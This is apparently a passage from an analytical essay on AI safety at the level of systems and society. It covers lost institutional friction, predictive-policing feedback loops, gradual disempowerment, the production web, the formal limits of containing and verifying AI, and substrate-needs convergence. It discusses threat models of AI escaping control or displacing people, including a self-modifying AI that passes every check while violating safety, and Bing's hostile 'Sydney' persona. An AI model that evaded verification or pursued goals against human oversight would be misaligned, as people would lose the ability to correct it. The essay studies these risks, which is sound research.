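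The method could also help teams of AI agents. If ethical limits disappear when a manager divides up the work, the manager can write them into every sub-task. An agent that prepares projections could refuse to start until it is told what they are for. But these steps wouldn't make agents listen to objections, and Shen and colleagues report that adding reviewers alone did not close the gap they found.

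A more ambitious proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a safety specification, a model of the world and a program that checks the AI against both. Großmann objects that its guarantees are only as good as the specification and the model, and that an accurate model is hard to get in an open and changing environment. The same objection applies to every assume-guarantee argument. Someone who raises it can still accept that safe parts can make a safe whole when the assumptions hold, so the disagreement is about whether they will hold.

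People are the hardest part to write a contract for. Boeing's safety assessment in effect contained one when it assumed how pilots would react to MCAS, and that assumption was wrong. An assumption can also become false over time. At the software company, people came to review a smaller share of the code, so an AI that relied on human review would have become less safe even if the AI itself hadn't changed.

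Still, people keep some contracts reliably enough that lives can depend on them. A green light is safe only if drivers on the other road stop at red, and nearly all of them do. The rule is simple, everyone can see when somebody breaks it, and the police can punish those who do. Engineers also keep the lights red in every direction for a moment, to allow for drivers who are late. "A person will read this carefully" is a much harder promise to keep, because it requires sustained effort and a careless reading looks the same from outside as a careful one. People may be able to meet the condition when it requires something brief and visible and the design tolerates some lapses, but I wouldn't expect them to stay alert for years beside a machine that is nearly always right.

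## When institutions adapt to cheap AI work

Institutions also rely on unwritten assumptions about people. A planning office assumes that writing an objection takes someone an evening. A police force treats its records as a measure of crime, although they also depend on where it sent its patrols. Governments and their citizens both assume that the government will need the citizens' work and taxes. AI can undermine all of these assumptions while doing what its users ask. Institutions then change how they work, and may serve people worse as a result.

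### Lost friction

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, argue that public administration depends on friction. It takes time and effort to comment on a proposed regulation, appeal against a decision or request public records. This keeps the number of submissions low enough for staff to read them. The mechanism has four steps:

1. An institution plans its staff and rules around submissions that take people hours to write.
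2. AI cuts the hours to minutes, and people submit more.
3. The staff cannot keep up, though the law often obliges them to accept and process everything.
4. The institution screens submissions by machine, makes them harder to file, or narrows its duty to respond.

AI can increase an institution's workload even when no submission is false or abusive. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes an assistant that lists deadlines, compiles checklists and explains form fields. The assistant restricts help with essays because many colleges allow help with forms but not with personal statements. A student who uses it to apply to twice as many colleges breaks no rule, but the colleges have more applications to read.

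A backlog grows when submissions exceed what the staff can handle. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 appeals a month. It can keep up with 900, but if 1,100 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 100 a month, and after a year a new appellant waits about five weeks. If 2,000 arrive each month, the wait after a year is twelve months. An office may therefore notice nothing while appeals rise from 500 to 900 a month, then fall steadily behind when they rise by only 200 more.

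People also have a reason to keep adding to officials' workload. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare this to a congestion game, in which each person's use of a shared resource slows it down for the others. Here the resource is officials' attention. Suppose 1,000 people each send one comment and the staff read them all. Then everyone has an AI write ten different comments, and the staff read 1,000 of the 10,000, chosen at random. They still read one comment per person on average, so nobody has gained, but about 35 percent of people now have none of their comments read. Anyone who went back to sending one comment would have only a 10 percent chance of having it read.

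A limit of one comment per verified person would stop this race, but *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2026 draft) argues that officials could still misjudge public opinion, even if every letter is honest. Officials often treat a clear, well-structured letter as a rough sign that its writer knows or cares a lot about the subject. Once everyone can use AI to write such letters, a fisherman who spent a weekend on his looks no more committed than someone who typed one sentence into a chatbot.

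An institution's response to a flood of AI-written submissions may do more harm than the submissions themselves. Complicated forms and fees for faster processing reduce the volume, but they favour people with money, time or lawyers. Screening by AI avoids this, but its errors then determine who gets a hearing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also expect automated decisions to be harder to challenge. A court can question an official under oath, but nobody can reliably confirm that the reasoning an AI displays is what produced its decision. There may also be too many decisions for anyone to review case by case, and the company that built the system may keep its workings secret.

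A surge in appeals could push an office towards a system whose decisions are harder to appeal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that losing the means to detect, contest and correct errors may matter more than any single catastrophic output. Hospitals and airlines make mistakes, but they stay fairly safe because people report the mistakes and learn from them.

There is little evidence that this is already happening to public offices. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention the activists who flooded American election offices with records requests after the 2020 election. Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections to finding documents. This shows how easily requests can overload an office, but the activists did it without advanced AI. Another of their examples is from January 2024, when robocalls with a synthetic version of Joe Biden's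 voice reached about 25,000 voters in New Hampshire. The calls were cheap to make and expensive to investigate, but they were fraudulent, so they are weak evidence about the effects of permissible help.

The software company whose reviewers could not keep up with AI-written code is a better-documented case from 2025 and 2026. It went through all four steps and ended up letting AI do much of the reviewing, without a visible collapse in quality. But the company controlled both the writing and the reviewing, so it could have slowed the writers down, while a public office cannot tell citizens to appeal less.

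Making submissions easier to write can also correct an existing imbalance. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) cites a Guardian report from January 2025 about an AI tool for contesting health insurance denials made by algorithms. When an insurer can refuse claims with almost no effort but a sick person needs several evenings to appeal, the difficulty of appealing mostly protects the insurer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes a similar point about public comments on US regulations, a process already dominated by organisations that can afford technical submissions. It proposes an AI that would explain a draft rule to the people it affects and help them contribute what they know. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that participation was unequal before AI. Whether it becomes more or less equal probably depends on whether officials become able to read more submissions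 as people write more of them.

Putting the friction back is difficult. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that a rich applicant can pay a fee repeatedly, and that admitting only qualified people does not limit how much they submit with AI. An institution can penalise abuse afterwards, but the offender can move to another institution unless the two share records, which would require extensive surveillance. Fees do reduce volume. After the European Patent Office introduced charges for excess claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims per application, though they kept the breadth of their protection by giving up some of its depth.

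Friction can also prevent harm more serious than a slow office. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who can break into familiar systems but would normally give up on a target with unfamiliar software. An AI explains how the software is built, interprets its logs and adapts existing code. A helpful AI might reasonably help an honest programmer with each of these tasks, but together they could make the attack possible.

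### Learning from data that the AI shaped

Ensign and colleagues' model of predictive policing shows how an institution can mislead itself with accurate records. They represent the software as an urn of balls, with a different colour for each district. The software draws a ball and sends a patrol to that district. If the patrol finds a crime, the software adds a ball of the same colour, which makes another patrol there more likely, but it adds nothing for crimes that no patrol finds.

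In a simpler version, a police force makes 1,000 patrols a year and divides them between districts A and B in proportion to the crimes its patrols recorded in each the year before. It starts with an even split. Crime is 20 percent more common in A, so a patrol there records 1.2 crimes on average, compared with 1 in B.

| Year | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
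|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| 2 | 545 | 455 | 655 | 455 |
| 3 | 590 | 410 | 708 | 410 |
| 5 | 675 | 325 | 810 | 325 |
| 10 | 838 | 162 | 1,005 | 162 |
| 20 | 970 | 30 | 1,164 | 30 |

In year 2, the split of patrols matches the true difference in crime. After that, the software counts the same difference again every year, so the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B grows by 20 percent a year. By year 20, A gets 97 percent of the patrols. Total recorded crime has risen from 1,100 to 1,194, so a police chief who judged the software by the number of crimes it helped find would think it was working well.

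If crime were equally common in both districts, a force that started with 600 patrols in A and 400 in B would record 600 crimes in A and 400 in B. The records would seem to justify the uneven split, and the force would keep it indefinitely.

The loop's speed depends on how much history the software uses. If the software uses all past records, as in the urn, old data slow the loop down. Starting from equal records, A's total would have to grow about 530,000-fold before A received 90 percent of the patrols, which would take far longer than any police force will last. If crime were three times as common in A, a 27-fold increase would be enough. So a proof that the loop eventually runs away does not show that it is a practical danger.

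The loop also has a fairly simple remedy, which is for the software to divide recorded crimes by the number of patrols. It then gets 1.2 for A and 1 for B every year, and the split stays at 545 to 455. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction with the same purpose. They also find that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop without removing it. In the example, if residents report another 600 crimes in A and 500 in B every year, wherever the patrols are, A's share of patrols settles at about 59 percent, still above the accurate 54.5 percent but far below 97.

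The correction works only if somebody knows how the AI influenced the data. A police force can count its patrols, but a bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

AI developers also face a version of this problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small, and companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent it. They could do so because Sydney was famous, and a subtler habit that spread from one model to the next would be harder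 to notice.

### The production web

Both mechanisms leave people in charge of institutions that work badly. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch described how companies might stop needing people at all. His story of a "production web" runs roughly as follows:

1. Software firms sell AI assistants that recommend more profitable decisions to managers.
2. Managers let the software run their staff directly. Companies that do so work faster than their competitors, so the practice spreads, and eventually software replaces most of the workers and managers.
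3. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade mainly with one another, until together they can keep going without any human business.
4. Their operations become too fast and complex for boards and regulators to judge. The companies go on expanding production and use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch stressed that the process does not depend on any particular company. If one firm became more careful or made its AI safer, a less careful competitor would take over its role and the process would continue.

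The early steps extend ordinary competition, but the last is harder to believe. The owners of these companies need water too, and an AI that was trying to do what they wanted would not poison them. An AI that pursued production for its own sake would be misaligned in Christiano's sense. Aligned AIs could still produce the disaster if each company caused only a small part of the damage and gained more from its own production than it lost from the damage it caused. Ordinary pollution has the same economics, and governments deal with it by regulation, so the story also needs an explanation of why governments would fail.

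### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people control them both explicitly and implicitly. They exercise explicit control through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They have implicit control simply because institutions need them. A customer can get a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century.

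| System | Explicit control | Implicit control | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Purchases, strikes, boycotts | Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers | AI does the work, and less money goes to workers |
| Culture | Criticism, education, moderation | Ideas need people to spread them, so an idea that destroys its followers tends to die out | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas |
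| State | Elections, public consultation | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, officials and willing compliance | AI companies provide the revenue, and machines do more of the state's work |

Implicit control is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. It breaks down when people can withdraw their cooperation and hardly anyone in power notices. Suppose a government raises 70 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and purchases. A general strike that halved those taxes would cost it 35 percent of its income. If AI companies paid 95 percent of all taxes instead, a strike that halved the rest would cost it 2.5 percent. The constitution and voting rights could be the same in both cases, but the second government would have much less to fear from ignoring its citizens.

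Several incentives push in this direction. Companies that insist on close human supervision may lose business to those that don't. A company can copy an AI for the cost of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social insurance that do not apply to machines. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and companies stop investing in a skill they expect AI to take over. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes using AI more necessary.

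Losing control of one system can then weaken control of the others. For example, voters might ask the state to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers would have the money and motive to lobby against this and to change public opinion. If they succeeded, their higher profits would give them more to spend on influence. A state that needed its citizens less might also use AI to shape what they read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

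Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a related transfer of power that can happen without mass replacement of workers. Most countries cannot train the most advanced models themselves, so their governments rent them. The developer sets the rules for what the model may say, including what policy advice it gives and which requests it refuses. So some authority passes from elected officials to the people who write those rules.

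Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute case, they can no longer secure basic needs because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. Even the relative case could count as an unsafe outcome if people could never regain control.

Permanence is the hardest part to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that anyone who predicts an existential outcome must describe a credible path to a specific permanent end, taking into account safeguards and people's chances of recovery. Kulveit and colleagues sketch an answer, arguing that the people who would want to reverse the process will by then have lost the power to do so. This makes recovery less likely but does not rule it out. A state may keep serving its citizens after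 it stops needing their money. Oil states offer a comparison. Many governments that live on oil revenue are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs its citizens' work, but it suggests that a country's institutions before the change matter.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out much of how societies react to technology. He credits Kulveit and colleagues with considering economics, culture and politics together, but objects that every feedback loop in their account makes matters worse, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and push back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike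 in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, protects workers more strongly than the United States does, so he thinks a single slide into "global and permanent" disempowerment is unlikely.

Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken the resistance, and that those who held out would lose to competitors who did not. The same could be true of countries, if cautious ones fell behind economically or militarily. The machine-breakers did resist, but Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of their revolts were often short-lived.

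Strikes also work because employers need the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, before AI has replaced the people who resist, which is also when the danger is least obvious. Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is implausible, but the opposition might still lose, and he doesn't claim otherwise. He expects serious conflict, possibly between groups whose livelihoods depend on AI and groups that have lost theirs, and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could be enough to start it. Such a conflict could itself be an unsafe outcome.

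### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology leads to a different objection, which concerns speed. They distinguish inventing a technology from adopting it, and argue that organisations can adopt it only as fast as they can change their habits, rules and training. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and workflows around the new motors. In areas such as medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, law and caution slow adoption further. Slow adoption would give people time to notice and correct problems.

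This is a good argument against expecting AI to take over hospitals or ministries suddenly, because those institutions have to decide to hand over their work. It is a weaker argument against expecting friction to disappear. A planning office may refuse to use AI for decades and still receive thousands of AI-written objections, because the people who send them can use AI without getting permission or reorganizing an institution.

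Slow adoption also doesn't refute a scenario that is already gradual. If competition keeps favouring automation, a country could still lose control, but over fifty years instead of ten. The extra time helps only if people use it to adapt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that institutions adapted to the printing press and the internet, but expect them to have years instead of decades to adapt to AI. They give little evidence for that estimate. Their stronger argument is that the same institutions must also regulate AI, so damage to them makes problems harder to correct later.

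### Could aligned advisers warn people in time?

If AI is on people's side, it could presumably tell them that they are losing control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned AIs could represent people in lawmaking that they lack the time or knowledge to follow, or notify them when a proposed law affects them. Explicit control might then become stronger than it is today, when most citizens don't know what their parliament is debating.

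Warnings would help most where people are harmed because they do not know what is happening, and less where everyone knows but nobody can stop it alone. Suppose each of ten companies can save £5 million by replacing its staff, but the lost wages reduce sales by £1 million at every one of the ten. A company that acts alone gains £4 million. If all ten act, each saves £5 million but loses £10 million in sales, ending up £5 million worse off. Like the drivers with the new link road, each company would gain by going ahead whatever the others did, even if an AI adviser explained the problem well.

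The advisers could go further and propose a binding agreement, which would spare each company the £5 million loss. They might well be better than people at negotiating one. But the agreement would need a working state to enforce it. The companies also have AI advisers, which would help them lobby against any agreement they disliked. And if millions of AIs took part in lawmaking on behalf of their users, parliaments would face the same flood as the planning office, though a simple notification would add much less to it.

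The objection is strongest today. Voters who receive a credible warning can still elect a government that acts on it, and that government still needs their taxes. If the warning comes after both kinds of control have weakened, people may understand their situation but be unable to change it.

### The pace so far

Adoption has been fast in some places. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that advanced AI is entering most industries. The companies that develop it now use it throughout their work, including to speed up research and do part of the oversight. This already makes it harder for them to tell whether their safety checks work. At the software company, AI was writing most of the code within a year of the technology chief's announcement. Factories took much longer to electrify, though programmers can try a new tool without rebuilding anything.

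But the same company ended up with more human reviewers than before, so fast adoption does not always mean replacing people. The effects on employment across a whole economy are harder to establish. The Singapore Consensus says researchers find the effects on labour and education difficult to study and forecast.

Even good employment figures might be weak evidence against disempowerment at this stage. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages collapse only later, shortly before AI can do everything. One would therefore expect wages to rise early on whether AI is a normal technology or the beginning of disempowerment. This is a reason for caution, but it is also a weakness in the theory, because early wage growth can't refute it.

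The share of national income that goes to workers would be a better indicator. If it fell from 60 percent by one percentage point a year, it would take 30 years to halve, so people would have time to see the trend. A government could also track how much of its revenue comes from its citizens' wages and spending, since a fall in that share would make it less dependent on its citizens even if employment stayed high for a while.

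## Whether the combination can be predicted

A government that tracks how much of its revenue comes from its citizens hopes to see trouble early enough to act. Großmann and Landry doubt that anyone can rely on early warning, because nobody can foresee how AI, its users and their institutions will affect one another. But writers who call something "unpredictable" may be making any of at least five arguments, which concern the limits of computation, the growth of small differences, predictions that change what they predict, knowledge that nobody has yet, and failures that are rare but have millions of chances to occur. Each argument rests on its own assumptions, and the last describes something fairly predictable.

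### No checker works for every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953, proving that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to harm. (A journal version followed in 2021.) Their proof has four steps:

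1. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program, and write a new one that first runs the old program in isolation and, once that has stopped, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if the old one stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

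Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. They define containment as a strategy that blocks the AI whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise, so leaving it switched off would not count. They assume that the AI can run any program and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world.

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a developer only has to be right about the program she intends to run. If she refuses to run anything she cannot check, she won't approve a harmful program, though she will reject many harmless ones.

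Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to a puzzle about "busy beavers", very simple abstract computers that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. No general procedure can identify them. In 1989, two researchers found a machine with five working states that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, the record for machines of that size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had been able to classify about 40 of the other five-state machines. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and confirmed the record. People can therefore settle particular cases of a problem that no procedure solves in general, although it is discouraging that confirming the record for only five states took 35 years.

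Developers can also design a program so that they can prove it safe, as they have for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods suit only narrow programs, whereas people would want a superintelligence to help with problems as broad as epidemics and poverty. This is a good reply if people have to certify the AI itself, but sometimes they only need to certify what it produces. If a very capable AI draws up a railway timetable, a short program can check that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track at the same time.

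Turing's and Rice's results apply to machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but a finite problem can still be too large to check case by case. If an AI accepts prompts of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> prompts to test. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reports that even in some bounded environments, checking is "PSPACE-hard" in the worst case, which means that no known method is always fast. It also proves that, for any checking scheme of the limited kind it studies, a self-modifying AI could develop so that the scheme approves every stage while the AI keeps violating the safety condition. The proof does not show that an AI is likely to develop this way.

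In *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no method of certifying alignment can be sound, complete and tractable, but that any two of these are possible. A *sound* method never certifies a misaligned system. A *complete* method certifies every aligned system and covers all inputs. A method is *tractable* if the time it takes to check a system does not rise too steeply as the system grows.

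| Property given up | Typical method | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exhaustive formal solvers | A proof, but only for fairly small networks |
| Completeness | Proofs over a limited range of inputs | A proof for that range, and no verdict outside it |
| Soundness | Test scores and attempts to provoke bad behaviour | A quick verdict on any system, which may be wrong |

Agarwal illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two numbers and should output at least 0.5 whenever both are between 0.5 and 1. A quick and sound method could certify up to 49 percent of the square of such inputs. At 64 percent and above, its results were inconclusive, and for the whole square it could only guarantee an output of at least 0.0002. The example is weaker than it looks for two reasons. The network was right on only 95 percent of a test grid, so its output may have been below 0.5 somewhere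 in the square, and a slower method could have checked such a small network piece by piece.

All these results concern software alone. Adding people to the system doesn't make a general checker possible, but it does provide safeguards that don't depend on one.

### Small differences that grow

Even someone who knows exactly how a system works may be unable to predict it for long. The standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of a population. Let *x* be the number of fish in a lake as a share of some maximum. The next year's share is

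*x*<sub>next</sub> = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

where *r* is the growth rate. More fish have more young, but crowding holds them back. The table follows two lakes with *r* = 4 that start almost the same.

| Year | Lake 1 | Lake 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

After ten years, one lake is nearly empty and the other is more than half full. The model contains no chance or hidden factors. On average, a small error roughly doubles every year, so forecasting ten years further ahead requires a starting count about 1,000 times more accurate (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024).

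The same formula can also be easy to predict. With *r* = 2.5, both lakes settle at 0.6, and the difference between them disappears. So feedback and a curved response aren't enough to make a system unpredictable, because the result also depends on how strong they are.

The thresholds and feedback in society that Großmann relies on may well behave like the lake with *r* = 4 in some respects. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of Landry's argument, contrasts two cases from physics. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out, but the orbits of three bodies around one another are not, because small errors grow. The human–AI system probably resembles the gas for some questions and the three bodies for others. An electricity company can forecast next Tuesday's demand from millions of households quite well, but nobody can say which of today's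 rumours will start a bank run. Pointing out that the system is complex does not show which kind of question AI safety is.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also fail because people act on it. If an app predicts a long drive, some drivers stay home and the drive becomes shorter. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues called this *performative prediction* and asked what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the previous version helped produce.

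Suppose that when the app forecasts *p* minutes, the drive takes 90 − 0.5*p* minutes. In a second city, drivers react more strongly, and the drive takes 150 − 1.5*p* minutes. A forecast of 60 minutes would come true in both cities. Each day, the app in each city uses yesterday's actual time as its new forecast. The table shows what happens if the first forecast is 58.

| Day | Forecast (mild reaction) | Actual | Forecast (strong reaction) | Actual |
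|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 61 | 58 | 63 |
| 2 | 61 | 59.5 | 63 | 55.5 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 60.3 | 55.5 | 66.8 |
| 4 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 66.8 | 49.9 |
| 5 | 59.9 | 60.1 | 49.9 | 75.2 |

The forecasts settle down in the first city but swing more and more wildly in the second. The outcome depends on whether a one-minute change in the forecast moves the actual time by less than a minute.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. Repeated retraining settles at a single point if

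ε < γ/β

where γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how strongly the slope of that error reacts to changes in the data. The proof requires the error to have a simple bowl shape, which the errors of large neural networks generally lack. For the traffic forecast, with squared error, γ/β is 1.

Even when the condition fails, the forecaster can adjust for it. If the app in the second city moves its forecast only halfway towards yesterday's actual time, the forecasts are 58, 60.5, 59.9 and then stay close to 60. Performative effects are therefore a bigger problem for a forecaster who ignores them than for one who allows for them.

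A forecast can also settle at a point where it is accurate and stable but unfair, as when police records kept supporting an uneven split of patrols between two districts with equal crime. The performative shift in people's own standards that Großmann describes could end the same way, with an assistant making its users perfectly predictable. Nobody appears to have measured ε for a shift that broad.

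### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict what people will discover, because anyone who could state the discovery would already have made it. The physicist David Deutsch developed this idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

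The argument applies to any predictor that is part of the system it is predicting. A very capable AI might foresee what human scientists will find next, but it could not foresee its own later discoveries in the same way. A human–AI system in which both keep learning would therefore sometimes surprise all its members.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turn this into a definition. An observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or strategies, and tries to predict later ones. The system is "open-ended" for that observer if it meets two conditions:

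- **Novelty:** However much the observer has seen up to some moment, there are always later products that are harder to predict from it.
- **Learnability:** The more of the series the observer has seen, the better she can predict any given later product.

A television that shows random noise fails the test because, once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise, nothing new happens. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels also fails, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, passes because it kept finding strategies that experts did not expect and could study to improve. AdA, an AI that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world, passed for about a month and then stopped producing much that was new.

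Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and they describe open-ended systems as increasingly unpredictable by design. They write that even if every exchange of knowledge between people and AIs is safe, the whole process may still produce problems nobody foresaw. Citing Deutsch, they suggest that these problems may be unavoidable but solvable once they arise, so people should build systems that adapt to new dangers and become stronger as a result.

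Popper's argument supports a hopeful reading as much as a gloomy one, because nobody can foresee the next remedy any more than the next danger. But a remedy only helps if somebody can still use it. Hughes and colleagues warn that people may lose the ability to follow what the AI produces. The system would then no longer be learnable for them, and they could not oversee it properly.

The argument also allows for many predictions. People can rule out a perpetual-motion machine even if they don't know what a laboratory will discover next year, and an insurer can require sprinklers without knowing which inventions will cause fires.

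### Rare failures at scale

If a failure has probability *p* on each use and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a million, this chance is about 63 percent over a million uses and above 99.99 percent over ten million. Großmann uses this to argue against the idea that nearly perfect alignment is good enough. He adds that a single failure may spread if an AI can copy itself, and that competition may favour AIs that behave worse.

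In this case the total is fairly predictable. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily, and on most days between 80 and 120. The company could not predict which users would be affected, but it could budget for the failures, compensate people and learn from each case, provided that no single failure is catastrophic.

The calculation matters more when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose this service has to keep the chance of even one disaster in a year below 1 percent. With 36.5 billion conversations a year, the probability per conversation must be below about 3 in 10 trillion. Testing cannot establish this because it would take too many conversations. The number of tests needed, all without a failure, to be 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below some limit is about three divided by that limit. Here that is about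 11 trillion conversations, as many as the service handles in 300 years.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Copies of an AI that share a hidden fault may all fail together, like the ten banks with one adviser, and the chance of any failure in a million uses could then be as low as one in a million. The formula also doesn't account for how severe a failure is, so the 63 percent is the chance of a disaster only if every failure is a disaster.

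### From "unpredictable" to "unsafe"

Even if all five arguments are right, it doesn't follow that the human–AI system is unsafe. Being unable to predict whether a disaster will happen is not in itself a reason to call it likely, just as not knowing whether a stranger speaks Finnish is no reason to bet that he does.

People can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Nobody could predict AlphaGo's moves, but by the end anyone could predict that it would win. Similarly, an aligned AI might constantly surprise its principal and still reliably do something the principal likes. This is a good reason not to fear surprises from a single capable assistant. It is less reassuring for the whole system, because AlphaGo was one player with one aim. When millions of AIs serve different people, none of them has to be aiming for a good result for everyone, as in the example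 of the drivers with the route adviser.

A system can also be unpredictable in its details but stay within predictable limits. In the lake with *r* = 4, nobody can say how many fish there will be in 30 years, but the share always stays between 0 and 1, and over a long period it is below 0.1 in about 20 percent of years. A bank that lets an AI agent spend at most £1,000 doesn't know what the agent will buy, but it knows the most it can lose on purchases. The limit doesn't cover other losses, such as a lawsuit over something the agent said, so someone still has to think of the right limits.

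Feedback may be the best answer to unpredictability. Suppose a warden wants to keep the fish in that lake at 0.75. The population would stay at that level if nothing disturbed it, but any deviation roughly doubles every year. Each year she counts the fish with an error of at most 0.001, calculates next year's population, and adds or removes enough fish to bring it to 0.75. Once the lake is near that level, she misses by about 0.002 and never has to add or remove more than about 0.006. She can keep this up indefinitely because she only needs to forecast one year at a time, even though she could not forecast the untouched lake ten years ahead.

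She does have to count the fish every year, act before the error grows, and have the authority to move fish. The lake must also have no point past which the fish can't recover, because she can't correct a population that has died out. Most of the mechanisms in the earlier sections threaten one of these conditions. A user whose wants have changed no longer reports an error, a tired reviewer stops counting, and a government that doesn't need its citizens may stop listening to them. Unpredictability is therefore most dangerous when people also lose the means to notice and correct mistakes, or when the harm can't be reversed.

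Human societies were unpredictable long before AI. Nobody foresaw the course of the French Revolution, and people have never had proof that their next invention would be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues note that billions of programs run on connected machines without any formal guarantee. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't lead to a nuclear launch, but people still use their phones. If a lack of proof made something unsafe, everything would be unsafe, and the argument would give no reason to single out AI.

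Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this everyday confidence extends to superintelligence. An AI's mistakes may indeed be harder to correct, because it may act faster than people can respond, the same model may run everywhere at once, and people have no long record of living with it. These reasons support a worry about safety more than the theorem does. But an aligned AI would presumably help people notice and correct mistakes, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

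### Substrate-needs convergence

Landry argues we can know in advance that correction must fail in the long run, however intelligent and well-meaning the AI is. *Substrate Needs Convergence* presents his theory as a claim about AI systems complete enough to form a machine ecosystem that could mine, manufacture and maintain everything it needs without people. According to the theory, evolution will gradually push such a system to expand until Earth becomes uninhabitable for living things. The "substrate" is the material something is made of, which is mostly carbon compounds for living things and silicon and metal for computers.

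The argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* goes roughly like this:

1. A self-sufficient AI must keep repairing, upgrading and copying its own parts.
2. These changes have effects that even the AI cannot foresee.
3. Some of the changed parts will happen to persist, grow or spread more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Stopping this would take more control than any system can have.
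6. Growth therefore gradually displaces the original goals, whatever they were.
7. Machines do best in conditions that kill living things, and they would win a competition for space and energy.
8. Over time, they destroy all biological life as a side effect.

An outcome can be unsafe without the AI turning against anyone. Even a single AI counts as a population of parts, much as a human body is a population of cells. The immune system kills most cells that turn cancerous, but some escape and kill the body. Selection among an AI's parts can act on code the AI has learned and new ways of connecting its hardware, as well as on random errors.

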